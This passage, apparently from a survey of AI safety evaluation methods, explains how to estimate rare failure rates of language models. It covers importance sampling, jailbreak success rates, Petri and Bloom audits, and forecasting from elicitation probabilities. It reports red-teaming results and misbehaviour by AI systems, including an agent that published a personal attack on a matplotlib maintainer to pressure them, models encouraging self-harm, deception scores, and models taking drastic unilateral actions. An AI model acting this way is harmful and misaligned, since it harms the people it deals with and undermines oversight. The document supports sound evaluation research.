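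Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show more generally that the required sample grows roughly as exp(L), where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(D/Q) over the target distribution. This criterion helps detect a proposal that differs greatly from real traffic as a whole. However, the neglected region adds only 0.001 × log(1,000), or about 0.007, to L, so the required sample grows by less than 1% even though half of all failures are missing. The criterion concerns averages of general quantities, and a region that barely changes L can still contain most of the severe failures.

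Chatterjee and Diaconis also criticise the common practice of collecting data until the estimated variance looks small enough. In a passage quoted in R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance*, they call the result "absurd", because sampling is likely to stop at a size unrelated to the problem's difficulty. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead. This detects a sample dominated by a few conversations, such as Owen's first attempt, but it does not help if the important conversations are absent.

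Arief and colleagues propose calculating a bound instead of an exact estimate, so that the result remains valid when the search for failures is incomplete. They first collect examples of failures and safe outcomes by any method. They then train a classifier, adjust its boundary so that no failure can lie outside it, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything inside. Apart from sampling error, this probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. A weak classifier draws the boundary too widely, which makes the bound higher than necessary but still correct. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds a lower bound from a boundary drawn inside the failure region, which gives an interval for the failure rate.

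The guarantee assumes that if a combination of conditions falls in the failure region, making any of those conditions more extreme also causes a failure. This is plausible in some driving tests, where a car that hits a vehicle braking hard would also hit one braking harder. Conversations have no obvious equivalent. A user who describes a suicidal plan more explicitly may be safer, because the assistant is more likely to recognise the crisis. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out failures beyond the region's boundary in the same way.

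## Searching for failures with adversarial prompts

A risk score can give a dangerous kind of conversation almost no chance of entering the test. Adversarial sampling looks for such conversations directly, with a person or another model changing the prompts until the assistant fails. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li et al., 2025) trains models to write such prompts and reports success rates of 100% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 85% for prompts meant to make a model state falsehoods. These rates don't measure how often the tested models fail in real conversations, though less extreme figures are easier to misread that way.

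### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

An evaluator cannot reweight the results of an adversarial search, because nobody knows how likely the search was to try each prompt or how often users send similar ones.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 adversarial prompts cause severe failures, and real prompts of the same kind cause them equally often. Those real prompts then add 0.3 times their share of traffic to the overall severe-failure rate.

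| Share of traffic made up of such prompts | Addition to the severe-failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 |

The same 30% is consistent with rates that differ by a factor of a million. The second row matches the running example if one crisis in 30 is of this kind and the assistant handles all other crises safely. Even if the evaluator knew which row was right, they would know only this region's contribution to the failure rate, because conversations outside it can fail too.

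A search also selects prompts by their results. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has an elicitation probability of 1%, about ten will elicit a failure. Those ten have a measured failure rate of 100%, but if the tester runs them again, each will elicit a failure only 1% of the time. The tester has used the same data to select the prompts and to measure them, which statisticians call circular analysis. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues take explicit measures against it when they estimate how readily models act without authorisation. Measuring the selected prompts on fresh answers removes this bias, but the prompts remain an unrepresentative selection.

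The success rate also depends on how hard the tester tries. *BLOOM-WILT* tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in 100 fixed scenarios where it might encourage self-harm. A judge model rated how strongly each conversation showed this behaviour. The average rating was 23.5% with one conversation per scenario and 51% for the worst of several. It reached 66.2% when the model playing the user could revise its approach after seeing earlier ratings. These figures are average ratings, not the share of conversations that failed, but success rates also rise with effort. For example, a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure in 100 tries.

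Near-duplicates distort the count further. Suppose 280 of the 300 successful prompts are rewordings of a single question about overdoses. Counting that question once leaves 21 successes in 721 attempts, or 2.9% instead of 30%. Neither figure estimates the failure rate in real use, since thousands of users might ask that question or none might. The usual margin of error for 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, about three percentage points, is also far too narrow because it assumes the attempts are independent.

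### Forecasting real rates from difficult prompts

Williams and colleagues tested whether a developer can estimate real failure rates from results on difficult prompts. OpenAI's safety reports include scores on Challenging Prompts, which are user prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Because they came from users, these prompts might be expected to predict failures in real use better than invented attacks. The team compared scores on them with results from its replays of randomly chosen conversations in nine categories of forbidden content.

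The simplest forecast is whether the real failure rate will rise or fall. If a new model fails on more Challenging Prompts than the old one, its real failure rate should be higher. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of those cases, and the replays did so in 12.

Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any Challenging Prompt and the team counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the Challenging Prompts were right seven times out of ten and the replays nine, and the difference comes entirely from two wrong forecasts for violent wrongdoing. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts were right nine times and the replays eight. The gap between 54% and 92% is therefore based on few cases. But the ties do show a weakness in the Challenging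 Prompts, because the real failure rate for extremism rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the rate on these prompts stayed at zero.

To forecast an actual rate, the team had to convert x, the share of Challenging Prompts a model fails, into q, its failure rate in real use. It assumed a separate relationship for each category:

log q = α log x + β

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Halving the score halves the forecast if α is 1 and has no effect if α is 0. The team chose the α and β that best fitted GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used them to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. Because zero has no logarithm, the team calculated the rate for K failures in N prompts as (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N.

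| Category (cases per 100,000 turns) | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from replays | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
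| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Three past models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. Repeating the fit with the published rates gives a negative α for violent wrongdoing (about −0.6) and sexual content (about −1), so a model that fails more of the difficult prompts gets a lower forecast. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the prompts for sexual content, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2. Its forecast was therefore 53.9, below GPT-5.2's real rate of 88.7, but its real rate rose to 110.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts, and the resulting forecast was 16 times too low.

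The replays gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories, and their average score was also better (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the replays had given the better forecast in eight categories, with p = 0.006. About three quarters of the replays' remaining advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing and sexual content.

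Forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts were also worse than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption was more accurate in five of the nine categories and had a much better average score. Including more past models would make the fit less erratic, but the prompts would still reflect the weaknesses of older models. A developer who fixes those weaknesses lowers the failure rate on these prompts, even if the new model fails just as often elsewhere.

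### What a search can establish

One confirmed failure proves that a prompt's elicitation probability is above zero. If a developer says that its assistant never calls a lethal dose safe, a single counterexample disproves the claim, however unusual the prompt. A search can also find failures much faster than random testing. In the running example, a tester who used all 20,000 conversations to test crises would expect 200 failures, compared with 0.22 in a random sample.

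Those 200 failures would be useful to a developer. *BLOOM-WILT* argues that an example is more useful than a probability, because developers can study the transcript to find the cause and use it to train the behaviour out or improve a monitor. But the same test would not measure anything outside crises. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) likewise distinguishes sampling that finds a rare event quickly from sampling that estimates its probability accurately.

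A search can also reach situations that are missing from past traffic, which replays would miss even if they oversampled dangerous cases. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations in the summer of 2026 to look for harmful behaviour by autonomous agents built on models from six companies. As a warning, it cites a real incident that replaying ordinary chats would never produce. An autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib, to pressure them into accepting code they had rejected.

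Searches can also supply scenario types for a later stratified or risk-weighted test. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of ordinary questions instead of single prompts, because small changes in wording can stop a finely tuned prompt from causing a failure and real users are unlikely to type it. They use two search methods.

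1. Generate random categories and a realistic question from each, using models trained on public chat data such as WildChat.
2. Have the tested model answer the questions, score how badly each answer breaks a chosen rule, and keep the worst cases.
3. Ask a strong language model what the worst cases have in common, and use its description as a new category.
4. Generate more questions from that category, from broader versions of it and from new random categories. Add the worst cases to the collection and return to step 3.

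A filter gives low scores to questions that openly ask for bad behaviour. In tests of seven models against 12 rules, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions. For example, when users asked GPT-4.1-Mini for a list of essential items for surviving prison, it recommended illegal weapons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often predicted that AI would rule humanity when users asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology.

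As Rahn and colleagues point out, a category can cause failures in deployment either because the model often fails in it or because many users' questions belong to it. A search for the worst average score favours the first kind. If a category makes up one in a million conversations and the model fails in half of them, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate. A category that makes up 1% of conversations, where the model fails once in a thousand, adds 10⁻⁵, which is twenty times as much. The evaluator should therefore count how often each discovered category occurs in real traffic and measure its failure rate with fresh prompts. This can make the estimate much more accurate. In the earlier example of a region that the proposal rarely sampled, knowing about the region reduced the relative error from 472% to 16%.

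Attack success rates are most relevant when real users are also searching for failures. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will reword a request, learn from refusals and try again. A test that gives a skilled tester the same tools and number of attempts estimates this person's chance of success, which a random sample of traffic cannot do. Attackers also share what works. A jailbreak that succeeds 30% of the time adds nothing to the failure rate until someone uses it. If it spreads to one in 10,000 conversations, it adds 3 × 10⁻⁵, which nearly quadruples the overall rate in the running example.

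### Attaching a probability to what the search finds

In its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, the non-profit research lab Transluce proposed a partial link between searching for failures and measuring how probable they are. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, the report's propensity bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's answers match a description of a behaviour.

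Transluce needed the bound to train what it calls an investigator, a model that writes prompts to make another model misbehave. The investigator learns from rewards. If the tested model misbehaves once in a million answers, almost every prompt gets no reward, so the investigator can't learn which prompts came closer to causing misbehavior.

The solution is a second model, the proposal model, which misbehaves much more readily. Write t(y|x) for the probability that the tested model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(y|x) for the probability that the proposal model does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the same approach and gives the reward for an answer drawn from the proposal model as

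λS(x, y) + log t(y|x) − log r(y|x)

S measures how clearly the answer shows the behaviour, and λ sets how much S counts. The other two terms lower the reward if the tested model is much less likely than the proposal model to give that answer. Making a bad answer more likely can therefore raise a prompt's reward, even if the tested model has not yet produced such an answer.

The connection to probability is easiest to see if every answer is simply safe or a failure and the proposal model produces only failures. The elicitation probability e(x) is then at least the average of t/r over the proposal model's answers. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

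log e(x) ≥ average of [log t(y|x) − log r(y|x)]

Suppose the tested model has three possible failing answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, so e(x) is 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the proposal model gives each of them a third of the time, every ratio t/r is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the bound is exact. If it always gives the same one, the ratio is 10⁻⁵ and the bound is a third of e(x).

The bound is of little use if the proposal model fails in ways that the tested model almost never would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that weighted estimates can have the same problem, because a proposal that produces failures with unnatural wording can miss the wording that the tested model would most naturally use.

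Transluce's investigators found prompts that led Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models to behave in worrying and previously unknown ways. For example, Qwen encouraged a simulated user with depression to injure themselves. But each bound applies to a single prompt, which contributes D(x)·e(x) to the overall failure rate. If a prompt fails at least 1% of the time but appears once in ten billion conversations, the evaluator can conclude only that the overall rate is at least 10⁻¹². In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods do not show how likely the situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or, for comparing models, building realistic simulations of users.

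An older approach trains a model to predict where a system will fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used such a model to estimate the probability that an agent fails from given starting conditions. A finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they also trained the model on data gathered while the agent was still in training. They then tested the conditions with the highest predicted risk, and found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer tests in two simulated settings. They also used the predictions to estimate the overall failure probability.

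The estimate was possible because the researchers knew how often each starting condition occurred. An assistant's developer could similarly train a predictor on the failures of earlier models and use it as the risk score for logged conversations. This approach would work best if the new model failed in the same situations as the earlier ones, only less often.

### What Petri and Bloom scores mean

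Developers increasingly let language models write the test conversations. Anthropic released Petri for this purpose in October 2025. Someone first writes a seed instruction that describes a scenario. An auditor model then talks to the tested model as the user and simulates any tools. Anthropic's diagram shows that the auditor can also rewind the conversation to try something else, or write the beginning of the tested model's reply. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 by the time it handed the tool over to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026.

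Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, each with two auditors and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores per tested model. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly trigger a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive, the model deceives in half of them, and the judge scores each transcript 0 or 1. The average deception score would then be 10/181, or 5.5%. Adding 70 more seeds of the same kind would raise it to 18% without any change in the model.

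Making the scenarios more realistic can also change the scores in unintended ways. With rewritten seeds and a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor, Claude models voiced suspicion of a test about half as often (a median drop of 47.3%). Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that the opportunities had probably become less obvious, so some models missed or ignored them. A lower score might therefore mean only that the model missed the opportunity. Realism remains a problem in coding tests. A judge comparing audits with real coding sessions found the audit more realistic only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real code and tool definitions raised this to 32.8%, according to Anthropic.

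Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for measuring one behaviour at a time. In four stages, a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios meant to provoke it, plays them out with the tested model and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Bloom's elicitation rate is different from an elicitation probability, which concerns repeated answers to one prompt. An elicitation rate of 20% means that 20 of 100 conversations provoked the behaviour, in scenarios that a model invented for that purpose. It also doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Gupta and colleagues say they lack a ground truth, because nobody generally knows how common these behaviours are.

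They instead checked whether Bloom could detect behaviour they had deliberately added. They instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared each instructed model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine quirks, but not for self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom responds to large differences in behaviour, but the differences between two well-trained models are usually smaller.

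Results also depend on the evaluation's settings. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the average score for one quirk was only about one point higher in the modified model than in the unmodified model, compared with about six points when other models conducted them. In a test of whether models favour themselves when acting as judges, the ranking of four Claude models depended on how much the evaluating model reasoned. Kendall's W, which equals 1 if all rankings are identical, was only 0.38 across four levels of reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, so some conclusions hold across settings.

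### Why Petri and WildChat rank models alike

As described earlier, Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri and WildChat rank 11 models almost identically, although Petri tests high-stakes situations and WildChat mostly everyday ones. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

An OpenAI model judged the WildChat answers and might have favoured other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll tried a second judge, o3, and the order of the 15 models in their full set hardly changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check cannot rule out a preference that both judges share. The Petri scores came from a separate published chart, on which Sheahan and Carroll inferred the names of unlabelled models from their release dates.

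Their first explanation was that the same tendency governs both everyday and high-stakes behaviour. If so, easy-to-run tests on everyday conversations would help predict which models are more prone to severe failures.

Their second interpretation was that everyday flaws largely determine Petri's overall score. Even in a scenario designed to reveal sabotage, a model may lose points for inventing facts, following instructions badly or complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll call this the more cautious interpretation but do not know which is correct.

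The WildChat test is too small for rare failures to have produced its ranking directly. At the running example's rate, a model would have only about a 10% chance of one or more severe failures in its 10,000 answers. The ranking must therefore reflect much more common faults, and the first explanation holds only if those faults are correlated with severe ones.

Progress may also account for some of the agreement. Newer models tend to do better on both tests, so the rankings could match closely even if everyday and severe failures had separate causes that developers happened to reduce in the same years. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this effect. Ranking those models only by Petri transcripts that contain a severe failure would then test the second explanation, if there were enough such transcripts to tell the models apart.

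## Repeating prompts and forecasting beyond the tested sample

In most of the designs so far, the evaluator grades one answer to each prompt. An evaluator could also send the same prompt many times to estimate its elicitation probability, which is how often the assistant fails on it. Repeating prompts can use the testing budget well or waste it, depending on how failures are spread across prompts. Some researchers also use the elicitation probabilities of tested prompts to forecast how badly the assistant will do on riskier, untested prompts.

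### New prompts or more answers

Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random and grades m answers to each. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(p̂) = B/n + W/(nm)

B is the between-prompt variance, or how much e(x) varies across prompts. W is the within-prompt variance, the average of e(x)(1 − e(x)), and comes from randomness in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance. For pass-or-fail scores, B and W add up to p(1 − p). Extra answers shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both.

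The next table gives the relative error for three assistants that all fail in 1% of crises, with 1,000 graded answers in each test.

| How crisis prompts fail | 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 10 prompts, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts always fail | 31% | 99% | 315% |
| 10% of prompts fail 10% of the time | 31% | 42% | 99% |
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 31% | 31% | 31% |

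An evaluator with plenty of prompts should grade one answer to each, because new prompts never give a less precise estimate than repeated ones for the same number of graded answers. How much they help depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a second answer to the same prompt adds no information, but if every prompt fails 1% of the time, it is as informative as an answer to a new prompt.

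Prompts are not always plentiful. If a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and grading one answer, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

m = √(cW/B)

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to programming tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* For the assistant in the middle row, W is ten times B. If crisis counsellors write the prompts and each prompt costs as much as ten graded answers, the best choice is ten answers per prompt, which gives about a third of the variance of one answer per prompt at the same total cost. Crisis prompts from the logs are cheaper, but a classifier has to search about 1,000 conversations to find each one. If that search costs as much as one graded answer, the best choice is about three answers per prompt.

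Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so the results were close to the table's top row. Even endless repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. But they tested common errors, with fairly little randomness in the answers. Repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + W/B, which had a median of 1.34 in their data and is 11 for the assistant in the table's middle row.

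Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate B and W. This can also work for rare failures if the evaluator has enough prompts from a dangerous scenario type. With two answers to each of 1,000 crisis prompts, each of the three assistants would produce about 20 failures. On average, both answers would fail on ten prompts for the first assistant, one for the second and 0.1 for the third.

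The evaluator also has to avoid counting repeated answers as independent evidence. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all five runs as though they were separate problems, the resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Near-copies of a prompt also make intervals too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used arithmetic problems made by changing the details in fixed templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.65 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.24 points with 100 problems from ten templates. An interval that assumes 100 independent problems has the same width in both cases, so in the second it contains the true score far less often than intended. Resampling whole prompts or templates, instead of single answers, gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

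### Finding the prompts that can fail

Repeating prompts can reveal more of the prompts that sometimes fail, even when it barely improves the estimated failure rate. If e(x) is the chance that an answer to prompt x fails, the expected share of prompts that fail at least once in m answers is the average of 1 − (1 − e(x))ᵐ. This share rises with m while the failure rate stays the same. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows both effects on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, were unsafe. With 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% were unsafe, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

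The same care applies to the finding by Angell and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. A request with an elicitation probability of only 7 × 10⁻⁵ has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The repeats do show that a single answer per request is a poor way to compare models. Qwen2.5-7B also gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, but it reached only 64% after 10,000 answers. These percentages depend on a very accurate grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests that the model always answered safely.

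An evaluator looking for failing prompts doesn't have to repeat every prompt equally often. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first five answers to each prompt, using the prompts' wording and meaning, and then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for another small model, Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random choice. For Qwen, picking the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. The method finds failures but doesn't estimate their rate, and its automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled answers.

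Repeating one prompt, no matter how many times, can miss the risk from small changes in its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. If the other 24 rewordings were as safe as the original, a user who picked one of the 26 versions at random would get a harmful answer about 1% of the time. Even a perfect measurement of the original wording would underestimate that rate by a factor of about 80,000. Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers after fewer samples.

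### Measuring small elicitation probabilities

If a prompt fails once in 100,000 answers, an evaluator needs about 100,000 answers to see one failure. Angell and colleagues reduce this number by applying importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by t(y|x)/r(y|x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

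Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer once in 50 tries, and the original model gives it once in 50,000. Each occurrence then counts as a thousandth of a failure. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model would contain about 20 of them, so the estimate for the original model would be 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which matches its true rate of one in 50,000.

A stronger alteration produces more failures, but the original model may almost never write them. Angell and colleagues therefore tuned the strength on a tenth of the requests and allowed the altered model to be mixed with the original. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This comparison is weak for the rarest failures. If ten of 10,000 direct answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, and the comparison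 left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. The lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, therefore have no such check.

The under-coverage described earlier is still a danger. Reichherzer and colleagues measured a case of it in a test of insecure code. None of the failing programs they had collected from the original model appeared among the altered model's failures, and two reweighted estimates were too low by factors of about 60 and 80.

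The ALE method needs two versions of a model, from before and after safety training. It exaggerates the difference between them in the unsafe direction until failures are common, measures the failure rate there, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the safer model. Suppose the exaggerated model fails 12% of the time, the rate falls fivefold with each step towards the safer model, and that model is 5.5 steps away. The estimate is then 0.12/5^5.5, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the rate actually falls sixfold per step, the result is 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimate nearly threefold.

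In tests on code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. In the insecure-code case where reweighting failed, the ALE estimate was 31% too high, but ALE's estimate of another rate was off by a factor of eight. Reweighting was more accurate than ALE when the altered model reproduced nearly all of the original's failures.

ALE grew out of a simpler method that Pernice and Aranguri described in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They fitted a straight line to measurements at several points between a model and a less safe variant. The 30-fold reduction in rollouts applies to distinguishing prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries from prompts that produced none, which is easier than accurately estimating each prompt's failure rate. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight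 line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid altering the model at all in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They apply the idea of splitting to half-written answers:

1. Start many answers at once, each with the same weight.
2. Pause at fixed points and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure.
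3. Copy answers in groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same.
4. Continue writing, and repeat until the answers are complete. The total weight of the failures is the estimate.

If ten of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous, they hold 1% of the weight. Making a total of 500 copies of them gives each copy a weight of 0.01/500, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping. In the main test, a very small model wrote toxic stories with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score was up to 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, single estimates varied by more than the true probability.

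This method lets the evaluator change the harm threshold after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity and reused their samples, the versions that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value in one test. Reweighted samples from models altered to produce outputs that met the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

| Method | Access it needs | Reported gain | Main weakness |
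|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | Misses failures that the altered model rarely produces |
| ALE by Reichherzer and colleagues | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | About 1,000 graded answers for rates down to about 10⁻⁵, plus many ungraded ones | Assumes a straight line |
| Weighted Ensemble by Liu and colleagues | Control over partial answers, and internal activity for the best results | About 2 times fewer answers in the main test | Can be worse than direct sampling |
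| Prioritised repetition by Broadwater and Broadwater | Prompts and answers | 1.9 to 2.5 times as many newly found failing prompts | Gives no failure rate |

Outside auditors often see only prompts and answers, so they can't use most of these methods. RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues' splitting method, works with that access, but its estimates apply to artificial prompts.

Even knowing every tested prompt's elicitation probability exactly would remove only W from the variance, leaving B. This would reduce the variance at most 11-fold for the assistant that fails 10% of the time on 10% of crisis prompts, and would not reduce it for the one that always fails on 1% of prompts.

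### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Elicitation probabilities can also show how likely the assistant was to fail on prompts where every sampled answer was safe. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e(x)), which rises as e(x) does. Among the riskiest prompts, they assume that the share S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ follows

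ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives this straight line for a wide range of distributions whose highest values approach a form called the Gumbel distribution. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the elicitation probability gives

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same fraction. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line.

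Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the top 1% reach an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. From the first group to the second, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third each time the fraction of prompts shrinks tenfold.

| Riskiest share of prompts | −ln Q | Elicitation probability reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
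| 1% | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 0.1% | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 0.0001% | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a failure about 1.7% of the time, although testing one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found none.

The forecast is sensitive to the top few prompts. If the top 0.1% had reached only 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces such swings but does not eliminate them.

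An evaluator can also use the fitted curve to estimate the severe-failure rate by averaging the elicitation probabilities along it. In the worked case, the riskiest 1% of prompts contribute about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the rate. About nine tenths of this comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, the part of the curve that the test did not measure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

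The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell with larger tests, from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to about 22 with 1,000.

Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given risk were off by a factor of about six on average. The bell-curve method was off by a factor of about 4,500 on the same task, because moderately underestimating the highest scores leads it to vastly underestimate how many prompts cross the threshold.

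Most of these tests used proxies for harm. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous information, or one key word in it. They could compute this probability directly from the model, without sampling thousands of answers. But a model can give the same information in many other sentences, and the key word can appear in a harmless answer. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for the key word anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

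The reweighted estimates of Angell and colleagues cover any answer that a grader considers harmful, so they could replace these proxies. Angell and colleagues tried this with their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request appeared in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Forecasting millions of conversations about subjects that the evaluator may not have sampled is much harder.

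### When a scenario type is missing from the sample

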